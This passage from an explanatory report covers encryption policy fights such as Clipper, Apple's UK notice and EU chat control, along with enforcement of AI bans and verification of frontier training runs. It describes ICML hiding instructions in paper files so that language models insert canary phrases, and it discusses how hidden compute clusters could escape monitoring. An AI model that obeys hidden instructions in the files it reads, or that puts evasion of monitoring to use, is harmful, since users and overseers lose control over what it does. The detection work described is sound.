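Export licensing also faced a challenge based on the constitutional right to free speech. In the early 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he would need a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas. The department's position was already awkward because it had allowed an engineer, Phil Karn, to export a book of encryption programs but not a disk containing the same programs.

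A federal judge sided with Bernstein, and in May 1999 an appeals court did too, by two votes to one. The judges objected to the licensing system because officials had wide discretion to refuse, faced no firm deadline, and made decisions that no court could review. A scientist might therefore wait indefinitely for permission to publish. A law against using encryption to commit a crime would not have had this problem, because nobody would have needed permission in advance.

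People sometimes overstate what *Bernstein* settled. The appeals court withdrew its decision a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on them. A different appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but governments can still restrict protected speech if they have a good enough reason. The litigation probably led the government to relax the rules sooner, though software companies and members of Congress were also pressing for the change.

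### The Clipper chip

Export rules did not restrict strong encryption inside the United States. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key while letting the police listen. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had designed it.

Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split into halves held by two agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with a wiretap order could collect both halves of the permanent key, decrypt the block and use the key inside to decrypt the call.

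The scheme's main weakness was that it was formally voluntary. A criminal could buy another phone, and a foreign customer had little reason to buy one that American officials could unlock. In a 1993 briefing paper, later made public, the FBI acknowledged that such schemes would work only if they were built into all encryption products, and that this would take legislation.

The chip also had a technical flaw. It was supposed to work only if it received a valid access block, but it tested the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and the block would be useless to the police. Few people bought the phones, and the government gave up on the chip. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015)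 reports that attempts in the 1990s to require access for law enforcement were eventually abandoned.

### Britain's orders to Apple

The British government has tried to get similar access from Apple through a secret order. The dispute is about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple normally holds the keys to most of what people keep in iCloud, including backups of their phones, so it can hand the contents to the police. When the setting is on, the keys exist only on the user's devices, and Apple can't read the data even if a court orders it to.

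British law allows the Home Secretary to issue a "technical capability notice", which requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. The company may not reveal that it has received one. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice covering its users worldwide, according to the *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) from FIPR, a British foundation that studies internet policy. Apple refused to build a way for investigators to get access, and instead stopped offering an encryption setting in Britain.

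American politicians objected to the order's worldwide reach. In August 2025 the US government said Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* reports that a new order followed. The new order applied only to users in Britain, according to Constantin (2026) in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about secret surveillance, had dismissed Apple's first challenge without deciding whether the original order was lawful. In August 2026 Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own case before the tribunal, said it had received notice of a second challenge by Apple.

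On 19 November 2026 the tribunal publicly confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Officials had refused to confirm this for almost two years, arguing that doing so would damage national security. The tribunal found that Britain's adversaries would learn nothing from confirmation that they couldn't find elsewhere, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. It has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and is expected to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Users outside Britain could still turn the setting on in late November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

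Under the order, most British users lost nothing they were using, because Advanced Data Protection was off by default and they had never turned it on. Those who lose it are people who care about security, including journalists, business travellers and careful criminals. They can still encrypt a file with a free program before uploading it, but this is less convenient, and few will do it for every photograph and backup.

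### Permits and blocks in France, Russia and Pakistan

France came closer than most democracies to licensing encryption itself. Under a 1990 law, anyone who wanted to keep the content of messages secret needed a product that the prime minister's office had authorised. Products that only proved who had sent a message just had to be declared. From 1996, people could instead use strong encryption if they left their keys with an approved third party.

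In January 1999 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced the end of this system, saying that it severely restricted the use of encryption in France without enabling the authorities to fight criminals effectively. That March the government raised the key length that people could use freely from 40 bits to 128, and a 2004 law removed the limit. France kept the power to demand decrypted messages or keys during an investigation. It had moved from a permit that mostly burdened law-abiding people to a duty that applies once the police have a suspect, although the suspect may still refuse to comply.

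Russia has targeted services instead of users. In April 2018 it blocked Telegram, a messaging app whose owners had refused to give the security service the keys to users' messages. Telegram routed its traffic through servers rented from Amazon and Google, so the regulator blocked millions of those companies' internet addresses, which cut off unrelated shops and other businesses. Many Russians kept using the app, and the government lifted the ban in 2020.

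Russia's later measures have aimed more at changing which apps people use by default. In August 2025 Russia began restricting voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and from September it required sellers to install Max, a state-backed messenger, on new phones. Determined users can ignore Max, but people who only want to keep in touch with relatives will probably, like those relatives, use whatever works and is already on their phones.

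Pakistan has tried registering users of virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a person's whole connection and hide which sites they visit. Companies use VPNs to protect their data, and other people use them to reach blocked websites. Officials can often recognise VPN traffic but can't see which purpose it serves, so the telecoms regulator asked legitimate users to register by 30 November 2024. The deadline passed without the threatened blocking, after government lawyers doubted that the law allowed it. The regulator has since moved towards licensing VPN providers, which are fewer and easier to find than their customers.

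### Scanning private messages in the EU

The European Union has been arguing since 2022 over whether companies should look for child sexual abuse in private messages. The European Commission's original proposal would have allowed authorities to order scanning, even of end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. A company that can't read messages in transit would have to check them on the user's phone before encryption, a method known as client-side scanning.

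In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages, according to a report quoted in Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*. Since then, the main question has been whether companies may voluntarily scan all their users or must scan only suspects (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*).

Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo already voluntarily scan messages for child sexual abuse. EU privacy law would normally forbid this, so they rely on a temporary exception that is in effect a general permit for companies to scan. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exception, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), and it expired on 3 April. The EU restored it in July, to run until April 2028. CADE's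 *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that the new version excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

Negotiators still disagree about the permanent law. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming, in which adults approach children to abuse them. The Parliament wants searches for known images only, aimed at specific users and approved beforehand, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A sixth round of talks on 29 September ended without agreement. The presidency of the Council, which negotiates for the governments, said afterwards that it had no mandate to accept the Parliament's model for private messages, according to Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026).

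The difference between known and new images matters partly because searching for new ones produces more false alarms. A company can find known images by comparing digital fingerprints, which produces few errors. To find new images or grooming, software has to classify the content, which creates the same problem as the detector for a hosted model's users, but on a much larger scale. If one message in a million is illegal, a detector that catches 90% of the illegal messages and wrongly flags one in a thousand lawful ones would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for every illegal message it caught.

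The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law. But on 1 December 2026 a French news outlet published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, to remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next talks are due on 8 December. Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) by Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law.

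If companies scanned messages on phones, they would see much more of what ordinary people send. But someone determined to avoid the scan could encrypt an image with a separate program before attaching it, and the scanner would have only random-looking data to check.

### Police access and everyone else's security

The police argue that encryption shouldn't put anyone beyond the reach of a judge. A British government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". This argument doesn't depend on catching every criminal. Technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrote in 2018 that criminals wouldn't simply switch services when they learned that one gave the police access.

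Some evidence suggests that many offenders stay with ordinary services. In December 2020 Facebook stopped scanning Europeans' messages because of a change in EU law. Over the next 18 weeks, reports of suspected child abuse material linked to the EU fell by 58%, according to the American centre that collects them. Facebook had been open about its scanning, so many of the people it had been catching either didn't know about it or hadn't bothered to move. The drop shows how many reports the authorities can lose when a popular service changes its default, though not how many reports led to an arrest or protected a child.

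Police agencies have also exaggerated the problem. In 2017 the FBI said encryption had locked it out of nearly 7,800 phones in a year. It later admitted it had counted many phones more than once, and the Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. That is still a lot of investigations, but a lawmaker who relied on the first figure would have greatly overestimated the benefit of access to encrypted phones.

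The security researchers reply mostly that access would make everyone else less secure. Abelson and colleagues, 15 specialists including some inventors of modern encryption, argue that nobody knows how to build a way in that only the police can use. Many services now create a new key for each conversation and delete it afterwards, so that a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages. A company that had to keep those keys for the police would lose this protection. The stored keys would also be a very attractive target, and the extra software would give attackers more flaws to exploit. If Britain could demand access, so could other governments, and some would use it against journalists and dissidents.

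Attackers have used systems built for the police. In 2004 and 2005 somebody used the wiretapping functions in a Greek phone network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had got into US phone companies and reached data connected with court-ordered wiretaps. The same officials then advised Americans to use encrypted messaging. Neither case involved a modern encrypted app, and a careful company might protect its keys better than a phone network did. But the phone companies also had strong reasons to protect their wiretapping systems, so the examples support the researchers' view fairly well.

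Abelson and colleagues also point out that after governments dropped the mandates of the 1990s, the internet flourished and the police found ways to get far more data than before. Phones record where people go and whom they contact, and encryption often leaves those records readable. This is a good answer to predictions that the police would lose all access to evidence, but a weaker one for crimes that consist mainly of what people send each other, such as sharing images of abuse.

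The police can also hack the devices of people who have deliberately chosen strong encryption, as they did with EncroChat. EncroChat's customers had paid for special phones, so a rule about iPhone settings would hardly have affected them. Hacking doesn't weaken the security of ordinary products if the police exploit a flaw that only one service has. But if the flaw is in software that everyone uses, the police have a reason to keep it secret, which leaves everyone exposed until someone else finds it.

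## Prohibited AI uses already in law and institutional rules

Governments, schools and scientific conferences have already banned some uses of AI. Anyone with an internet connection can check for some of these uses, but only the user may know about others. The best-known bans are in Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act originally banned eight practices. It bans AI systems that harmfully manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities, give them unfair social scores, or predict from profiling alone whether they will commit a crime. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying photographs, and using people's faces or bodies to infer such things as their political opinions. The other two bans cover emotion recognition at work or in education, and live facial recognition by the police.

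An employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. But a call centre may use the same kind of software to detect anger in its customers. Calls include both the worker's voice and the customer's, so an outsider who learns that the company bought the software still doesn't know which of them it is used on. Workers may find out if a manager mentions their scores, but a manager can use the scores to decide whom to promote without telling them. In countries where employers have to consult staff representatives before installing monitoring software, the representatives are probably more likely than individual workers to notice.

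The Act's ban on live facial recognition, which it calls "real-time" remote biometric identification, allows some licensed uses. Police may use the technology in public places to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. The country must first pass a law allowing this, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours, but if they are refused, they must stop and delete the results. They must also notify two regulators of each use.

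This procedure documents lawful searches well, but police who ignored it would leave no such record. A street camera looks the same whether or not software is comparing the faces it films. New Orleans had a similar problem when its police left arrests out of their reports.

These bans took effect in February 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains who enforces them. The Commission's AI Office covers systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. National authorities cover the rest, including most employers and police forces.

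Enforcement is at an early stage. Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, in telemarketing and other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). Telemarketing is a sensible place to look because its staff spend the day on calls that software can analyse. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the Act's first enforcement test, but these probably fall under the Act's duties for model developers, not Article 5.

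### The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes

In July 2026 the EU added two more bans to Article 5. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The bans began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

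The amendment sets different tests for providers and users. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make such images. A provider of a general image generator also breaks it if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get them without significant technical modification, and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images, so generating one by accident is not a violation.

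Inspectors can check much of a provider's compliance without watching real users. They can open the app, type a request and see what it produces, and a second inspector can repeat the check. Testing for child abuse material might itself be a crime, so the amendment allows for legitimate testing where national law provides a defence.

Judging whether safeguards are adequate is harder, especially for open-weight models. The amendment's preamble suggests measures such as filters, training the model to refuse, and abuse detection, and says that corrective measures should take account of how the provider released the system. But users could easily delete the filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion. If regulators regard deleting such a filter as a significant modification, a provider could comply with a safeguard that hardly hinders anyone who wants to remove it. If they don't, the provider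 might be in breach as soon as it releases the model.

The Act's duties on users don't apply to purely personal activity, so only other laws restrict someone who makes such an image at home for private use. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to punish people who make a sexual deepfake of an adult and then make it accessible to the public, where the victim has some chance of discovering it. EU law is stricter about child abuse material and generally makes possessing it a crime.

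The size of the provider affects how much the penalty deters. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A small company with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €140,000. If it had only a 2% chance of being fined, its expected loss would be at most €2,800, which is unlikely to deter a company whose whole business is undressing people in photographs. But such a company has to advertise, so its chance of being fined should be much higher than 2% if it is within the authorities' reach.

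### Who would notice a breach of 127 prohibitions

Schwab and colleagues checked the AI rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, for ways to detect breaches. They found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, in laws, official guidance, strategies and bills not yet passed. Of these, 56% don't mention who would notice a breach.

More than half of the others rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and another 30% mention monitoring without naming who should do it. Only 14%, or about eight of the original 127, name somebody else, such as a ministry that buys AI systems in Japan, an election official in Singapore, or the police and sectoral regulators in Taiwan. No rule in the collection requires a dedicated AI regulator to monitor for breaches of a prohibition. Even the EU's AI Office has no such duty, although it has the power to punish some breaches.

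Absolute bans are the least likely to specify a way to detect violations. Of the 39 in the collection, 27 (69%) specify none. The other 88 prohibitions are mostly conditional bans, which allow the activity in some circumstances, and restrictions, which limit it without banning it. The overall figures imply that about half of these 88 specify no detection method.

Schwab and colleagues explain the difference by where each kind of rule appears. Absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or fear for one's reputation. Conditional bans mostly belong to administrative systems that already have supervisors, such as product safety regulation. About 90% of the EU's prohibitions are conditional, and most of them name a way to detect a breach.

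This explanation is plausible, so the wording of a ban may matter less than the institution that enforces it. A legislature could presumably assign inspectors to an absolute ban, or write a conditional one that nobody supervises. The comparison therefore doesn't show that adding exceptions to a ban would by itself improve detection.

Schwab and colleagues also note that they recorded what the texts specify about detection, not whether anyone carries it out or how well. This caveat matters most for criminal law. A burglary statute doesn't usually name anyone to watch for burglars, because the police already have that job and victims will call them. A criminal ban on sexual deepfakes may work similarly once the images circulate. Omitting detection from the text is a more serious defect when the banned act has no obvious victim or its victims don't know about it.

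The gap is also wide for the most dangerous capabilities. Of the 24 prohibitions that restrict what a system can do, only two-fifths specify a way to detect a breach. Just one prohibition covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive hacking. No prohibition states the level of capability at which it takes effect, so an inspector wouldn't know what test result counts as a breach. The study left out military and national security rules, some of which are secret, so governments may have restricted more than the study counted.

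### New York City's hiring law

Even when a rule requires public disclosure, outsiders may be unable to tell who has broken it. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

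For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Surveys suggest that AI hiring tools are common, so some of the other employers were probably using one, but the students couldn't tell which ones had broken the law.

An employer without a report might not use an automated tool, or might use one in a way the law doesn't cover. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation,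 in which the public can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad audit. It could lead to a discrimination case that costs much more than the fines, which range from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most about $550,000 a year for a single continuing one. Nearly all the published audits met a common rule of thumb, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. This may be because most of the tools were fair, or because employers with worse results didn't publish their audits.

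New York City enforced its AI hiring law mainly through complaints from applicants, who seldom know what software an employer uses or how much weight it gives the score. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its own reviews. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

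So poor enforcement caused some of the failure, and the city could fix that without changing the law. But the auditors could only call their 17 cases "potential", because a missing report doesn't prove that the employer needed one. The city could solve this by requiring every large employer to declare whether and how it uses an automated hiring tool. An employer that said nothing would then be in breach, and investigators could check for false declarations using software vendors' customer lists.

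### Bans on AI in peer review

Peer reviewers work alone, so a conference that bans AI assistance has little chance of seeing anyone use it. In 2026, the organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, found a way to catch some offenders. They had one policy that allowed reviewers limited help from large language models and another that allowed none. Reviewers assigned to the stricter policy had agreed to it beforehand.

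The organisers hid an instruction in the file of each paper they sent out for review. A human reader wouldn't normally see it, but a language model given the file would read it. The instruction was to include in the review two phrases that the organisers had picked at random from a list of about 170,000. The list allows more than 14 billion pairs, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to write the right two phrases by chance. The organisers also checked the flagged reviews by hand.

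In March 2026 the conference's organizers reported that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI had submitted 795 reviews containing the phrases. The conference requires many authors to review in return for having their own work considered, so the organizers rejected 497 papers linked to these reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. Rejection is a severe penalty for a researcher, and it also fell on co-authors who may have done nothing wrong.

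The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that figure is a poor measure of how many reviewers cheated. The total includes reviews under the policy that allowed some AI use, so the share must have been higher among reviewers who had promised to use none. The check also caught only people who gave the whole file to a model and kept the phrases in the result. It would miss reviewers who pasted in parts of the paper, asked a model to rewrite their own notes, or removed sentences that looked odd. Some models may also have failed to follow the instruction.

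A flag from this check was much closer to proof than one from an ordinary AI detector, which looks for a writing style that some people also use. But the check works best on people who don't know about it. Reviewers can now search a file for hidden text before giving it to a model, so the organisers will probably catch fewer careful reviewers next time. The organisers explained their method anyway, whereas WhatsApp lost its contempt case against NSO because it wouldn't explain its own. They could be open because they had already caught the people they wanted to punish, and they can hide something different next year.

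### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

A district can enforce part of such a ban by itself by blocking AI services on its own computers and networks and no longer buying software that includes them. Teachers can also see what pupils are doing in class. But these measures don't stop a pupil from using AI on a phone at home, and a parent who notices may not mind. Software meant to detect AI writing will also wrongly flag some honest pupils' work, and a child may find it hard to prove they wrote an essay themselves.

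Making the forbidden help less useful is a better option for schools than looking for offenders. If pupils write their graded essays in class, or answer questions about work they did at home, they can't use a chatbot to earn the marks. They could still have one do the practice exercises meant to teach them to write, but they would then do badly in the classroom test. This approach is easier with younger children, who do more of their work in front of a teacher, so New York's narrower ban is probably also the easier one to enforce.

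### Use limits in open-weight licences

Companies that release open-weight models often attach a licence listing forbidden uses. This licence is a private contract or a copyright permission, not a government licence. When US officials asked about the risks of open models, Meta cited its Llama 2 policy, which prohibits certain high-risk uses. California's AI Transparency Act also relies on licence terms. It requires the makers of some generative AI systems to put a hidden label in their output and to make licensees keep the label working. A maker that learns a licensee has disabled the label must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

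Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce many of the restrictions in AI terms of use. A copyright licence works because copying the material without permission would be illegal. But a model's weights are numbers that a computer calculated during training, and they may count as a purely functional object that copyright doesn't protect. If so, a user may not need the developer's permission to copy them, and breaking the licence terms has no consequences under copyright law.

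A developer could instead argue that the user agreed to a contract, but some US courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so it doesn't cover someone who gets a copy of the model from a user or finds its output online. Henderson and Lemley think US laws against hacking and breaking digital locks would offer developers only limited help.

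Developers' behaviour gives some support to these doubts. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its use terms, although some had suspended accounts on their own platforms. Stable Diffusion's licences contained prohibitions that would cover sexual images of real people, but many people made such images anyway. Lawsuits cost money and bring a developer little in return, but Henderson and Lemley don't think this fully explains the lack of them, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world.

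The law is uncertain, but even a developer that was sure of winning would still have to find out who had broken the terms, and it cannot see how anyone uses a downloaded model. The terms may still influence companies whose lawyers read them before approving a model, but they probably have much less effect on someone already willing to break the criminal law.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislatures decide which uses of AI are harmful and restrict them directly. They point out that developers also use their terms to stop competitors from training rival models, and that broad terms can discourage honest research. A public authority doesn't need to own the model or have a contract with the user to enforce a law. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The city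 could find these operators without seeing anyone run a model, because they were offering the service to the public.

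## What can be observed of frontier AI at each stage

Unlike those websites, secret training runs and private chatbot requests aren't public, so a regulator needs other signs of them. These signs are strongest while a company is training a large model and much weaker once the model is a finished file.

| Stage | Who can see it, and how soon | Can they tell a forbidden purpose from a permitted one? |
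|---|---|---|
| Large training run | The developer and any cloud company, from the start. Governments, including foreign ones, may see the building earlier. | Rarely from outside. Inspectors with access to the records might. |
| Stored model file | The developer. Others usually learn of a copy only when someone uses, publishes or reports it. | No, though tests can show what the model is able to do. |
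| Use inside the developer | Staff, immediately. Governments, only if someone tells them. | Staff often can. |
| Hosted use by customers | The provider, within seconds or after weeks of investigation. | Sometimes, by looking at many requests together. |
| Use of a downloaded model | The user and any colleagues. A cloud company knows who has rented its computers. | Usually only from what the user does next. |

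### Finding a large training run

A large training run takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an international limit on training into three tasks for governments: finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and making sure that nobody uses a monitored chip to break the agreement.

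New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre, or halt production if tracking failed.

Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings that house them for only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips to an owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

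Satellites can help to find data centres. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments can find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. Even a facility of 100,000 might escape notice if somebody tried to hide it, though that would be difficult.

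Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis. In that analysis, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four misses don't show that smaller data centres are impossible to detect, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about.

Finding a data centre doesn't show what it is used for. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) consider satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. An electricity company can see a large, steady load, but a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine has one too. A cloud company knows more because it can see who is renting its chips and how many. But the same chips can be used to model the climate or simulate a war, as Hickey (2024)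 points out in *The GPT Dilemma*. Hickey still considers computing power more promising to monitor than data or algorithms.

### A useful proxy that is losing its value

Lawmakers have used training compute, the number of operations in a training run, as a proxy for what a model can do. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that this was reasonable because more compute has predictably improved models, and because regulators can measure it, detect it and restrict access to it by controlling a concentrated supply of chips. Daley adds that a large run leaves evidence before the model is finished, while there is still time to respond.

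How well this works depends on where lawmakers set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed international agreements with strict limits of 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would take about three days to reach the lowest limit, nine or ten months to reach California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, and eight years to reach the highest limit. A cluster of 1,000, which satellites would probably miss, could reach the lowest limit in a month.

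A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as developers find more efficient methods. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take an eighth of that in three years, and 10,000 H100s could do the work in five weeks. A legislature could lower the threshold to keep up, but the rule would cover more organisations and smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the threshold falls, the search for hidden facilities will fail before the other two tasks do.

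Developers can also improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this can produce frontier capabilities without any additional training compute. Regulators could count the compute used for answers too, but *Beyond Training* predicts that this measure will also lose its value, because efficiency is improving there as well. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation. The small model may then have abilities that its own training compute wouldn't suggest.

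Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accept that governments probably can't prevent violations at a fixed level of compute or capability forever. They see monitoring as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before they spread. A threshold that works for only a few years could still be worth having.

### Six layers and the weakest link

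Baker and colleagues consider rules on work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. They would have the owners of large clusters declare which chips they have and what they run on them. An inspector then has four things to check:

- whether the declared work happened as described
- whether the models, data and code comply with the rules
- whether known data centres did any undeclared work
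- whether there are any hidden data centres.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways, or "layers", of making these checks. One uses security features inside the chips to record what the chips do. Another uses devices that intercept the data passing between chips. A third uses sensors that measure power use, which can help show whether the chips did more work than the owner declared. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

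Each layer could in principle cover all four checks, so an inspector could use several in case one fails. For example, if three layers each had a 50% chance of detecting undeclared work in a known data centre, and their failures were independent, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one would detect it.

Strength in one check doesn't make up for weakness in another, because each covers a different kind of violation and a violator needs to get past only one. Suppose four checks would catch 90%, 90%, 80% and 20% of the violations they cover. A violator who knows this will choose the kind that inspectors catch 20% of the time. The overall chance of detection is therefore about 20%, not the average of 70%, and improving the first check to 99% wouldn't raise it. Baker and colleagues note that this is an approximation, since the least detectable violation may be too expensive to attempt,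 and small violations of several kinds can add up to a large one.

If Koopmanschap and Barten are right, the search for hidden data centres will increasingly be the weakest check. They found that existing proposals focus more on chips that inspectors already know about. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data going in and out of a known cluster, and leaves hidden clusters to other researchers. Focusing on known chips may still be a sensible use of research money, since progress on hidden facilities could be much harder.

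Most of the technical layers also need years of work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip features, interception devices and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews much sooner, but the results would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

### How better monitoring can prevent an agreement

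Daley argues that improving the technology may make an agreement harder to reach. Daley's example is a treaty that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, an inspector might ask for lists of chips, network traffic and records of how busy the machines were. This information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which data centres do secret military work.

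Better analysis of such records reveals more violations but also more secrets. A government has to consider what a rival might learn from today's records with future software, so it may hand over less. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying.

In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, new technology that detects more violations from the same records makes agreement easier. But if it exposes secrets faster than it exposes violations, it can make agreement impossible.

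Engineers may be able to separate test results from secrets about the model. Baker and colleagues describe secure computers that would test a company's secret model and release only the result, such as pass or fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted some of this technology with Anthropic. Daley cites research that reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but regards the technology as unproven against a hostile state. Daley's vicious circle is also unproven, since no such treaty exists, though the test-ban talks make it easy to believe.

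Detection can also come too late. Daley writes that inspectors have "information, not a warning" if they discover a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model.

### Stored model files

People can copy a finished model in seconds and send it abroad without moving anything physical, as Koonin (2026) notes in *Regulating AI Development*. The developer's security staff may notice a theft, but outsiders usually can't detect it until someone uses the copy. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips rather than files partly because files take up so little space. They suggest that developers might encrypt a model so that it runs only on chips with approved security features, which would let inspectors monitor the file through the hardware.

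If inspectors obtain a model's file, they can test what the model can do, but not how its owner intends to use it. Hickey gives the example of a model trained to help with medical diagnosis, which an army could adapt to decide which wounded soldiers to treat first.

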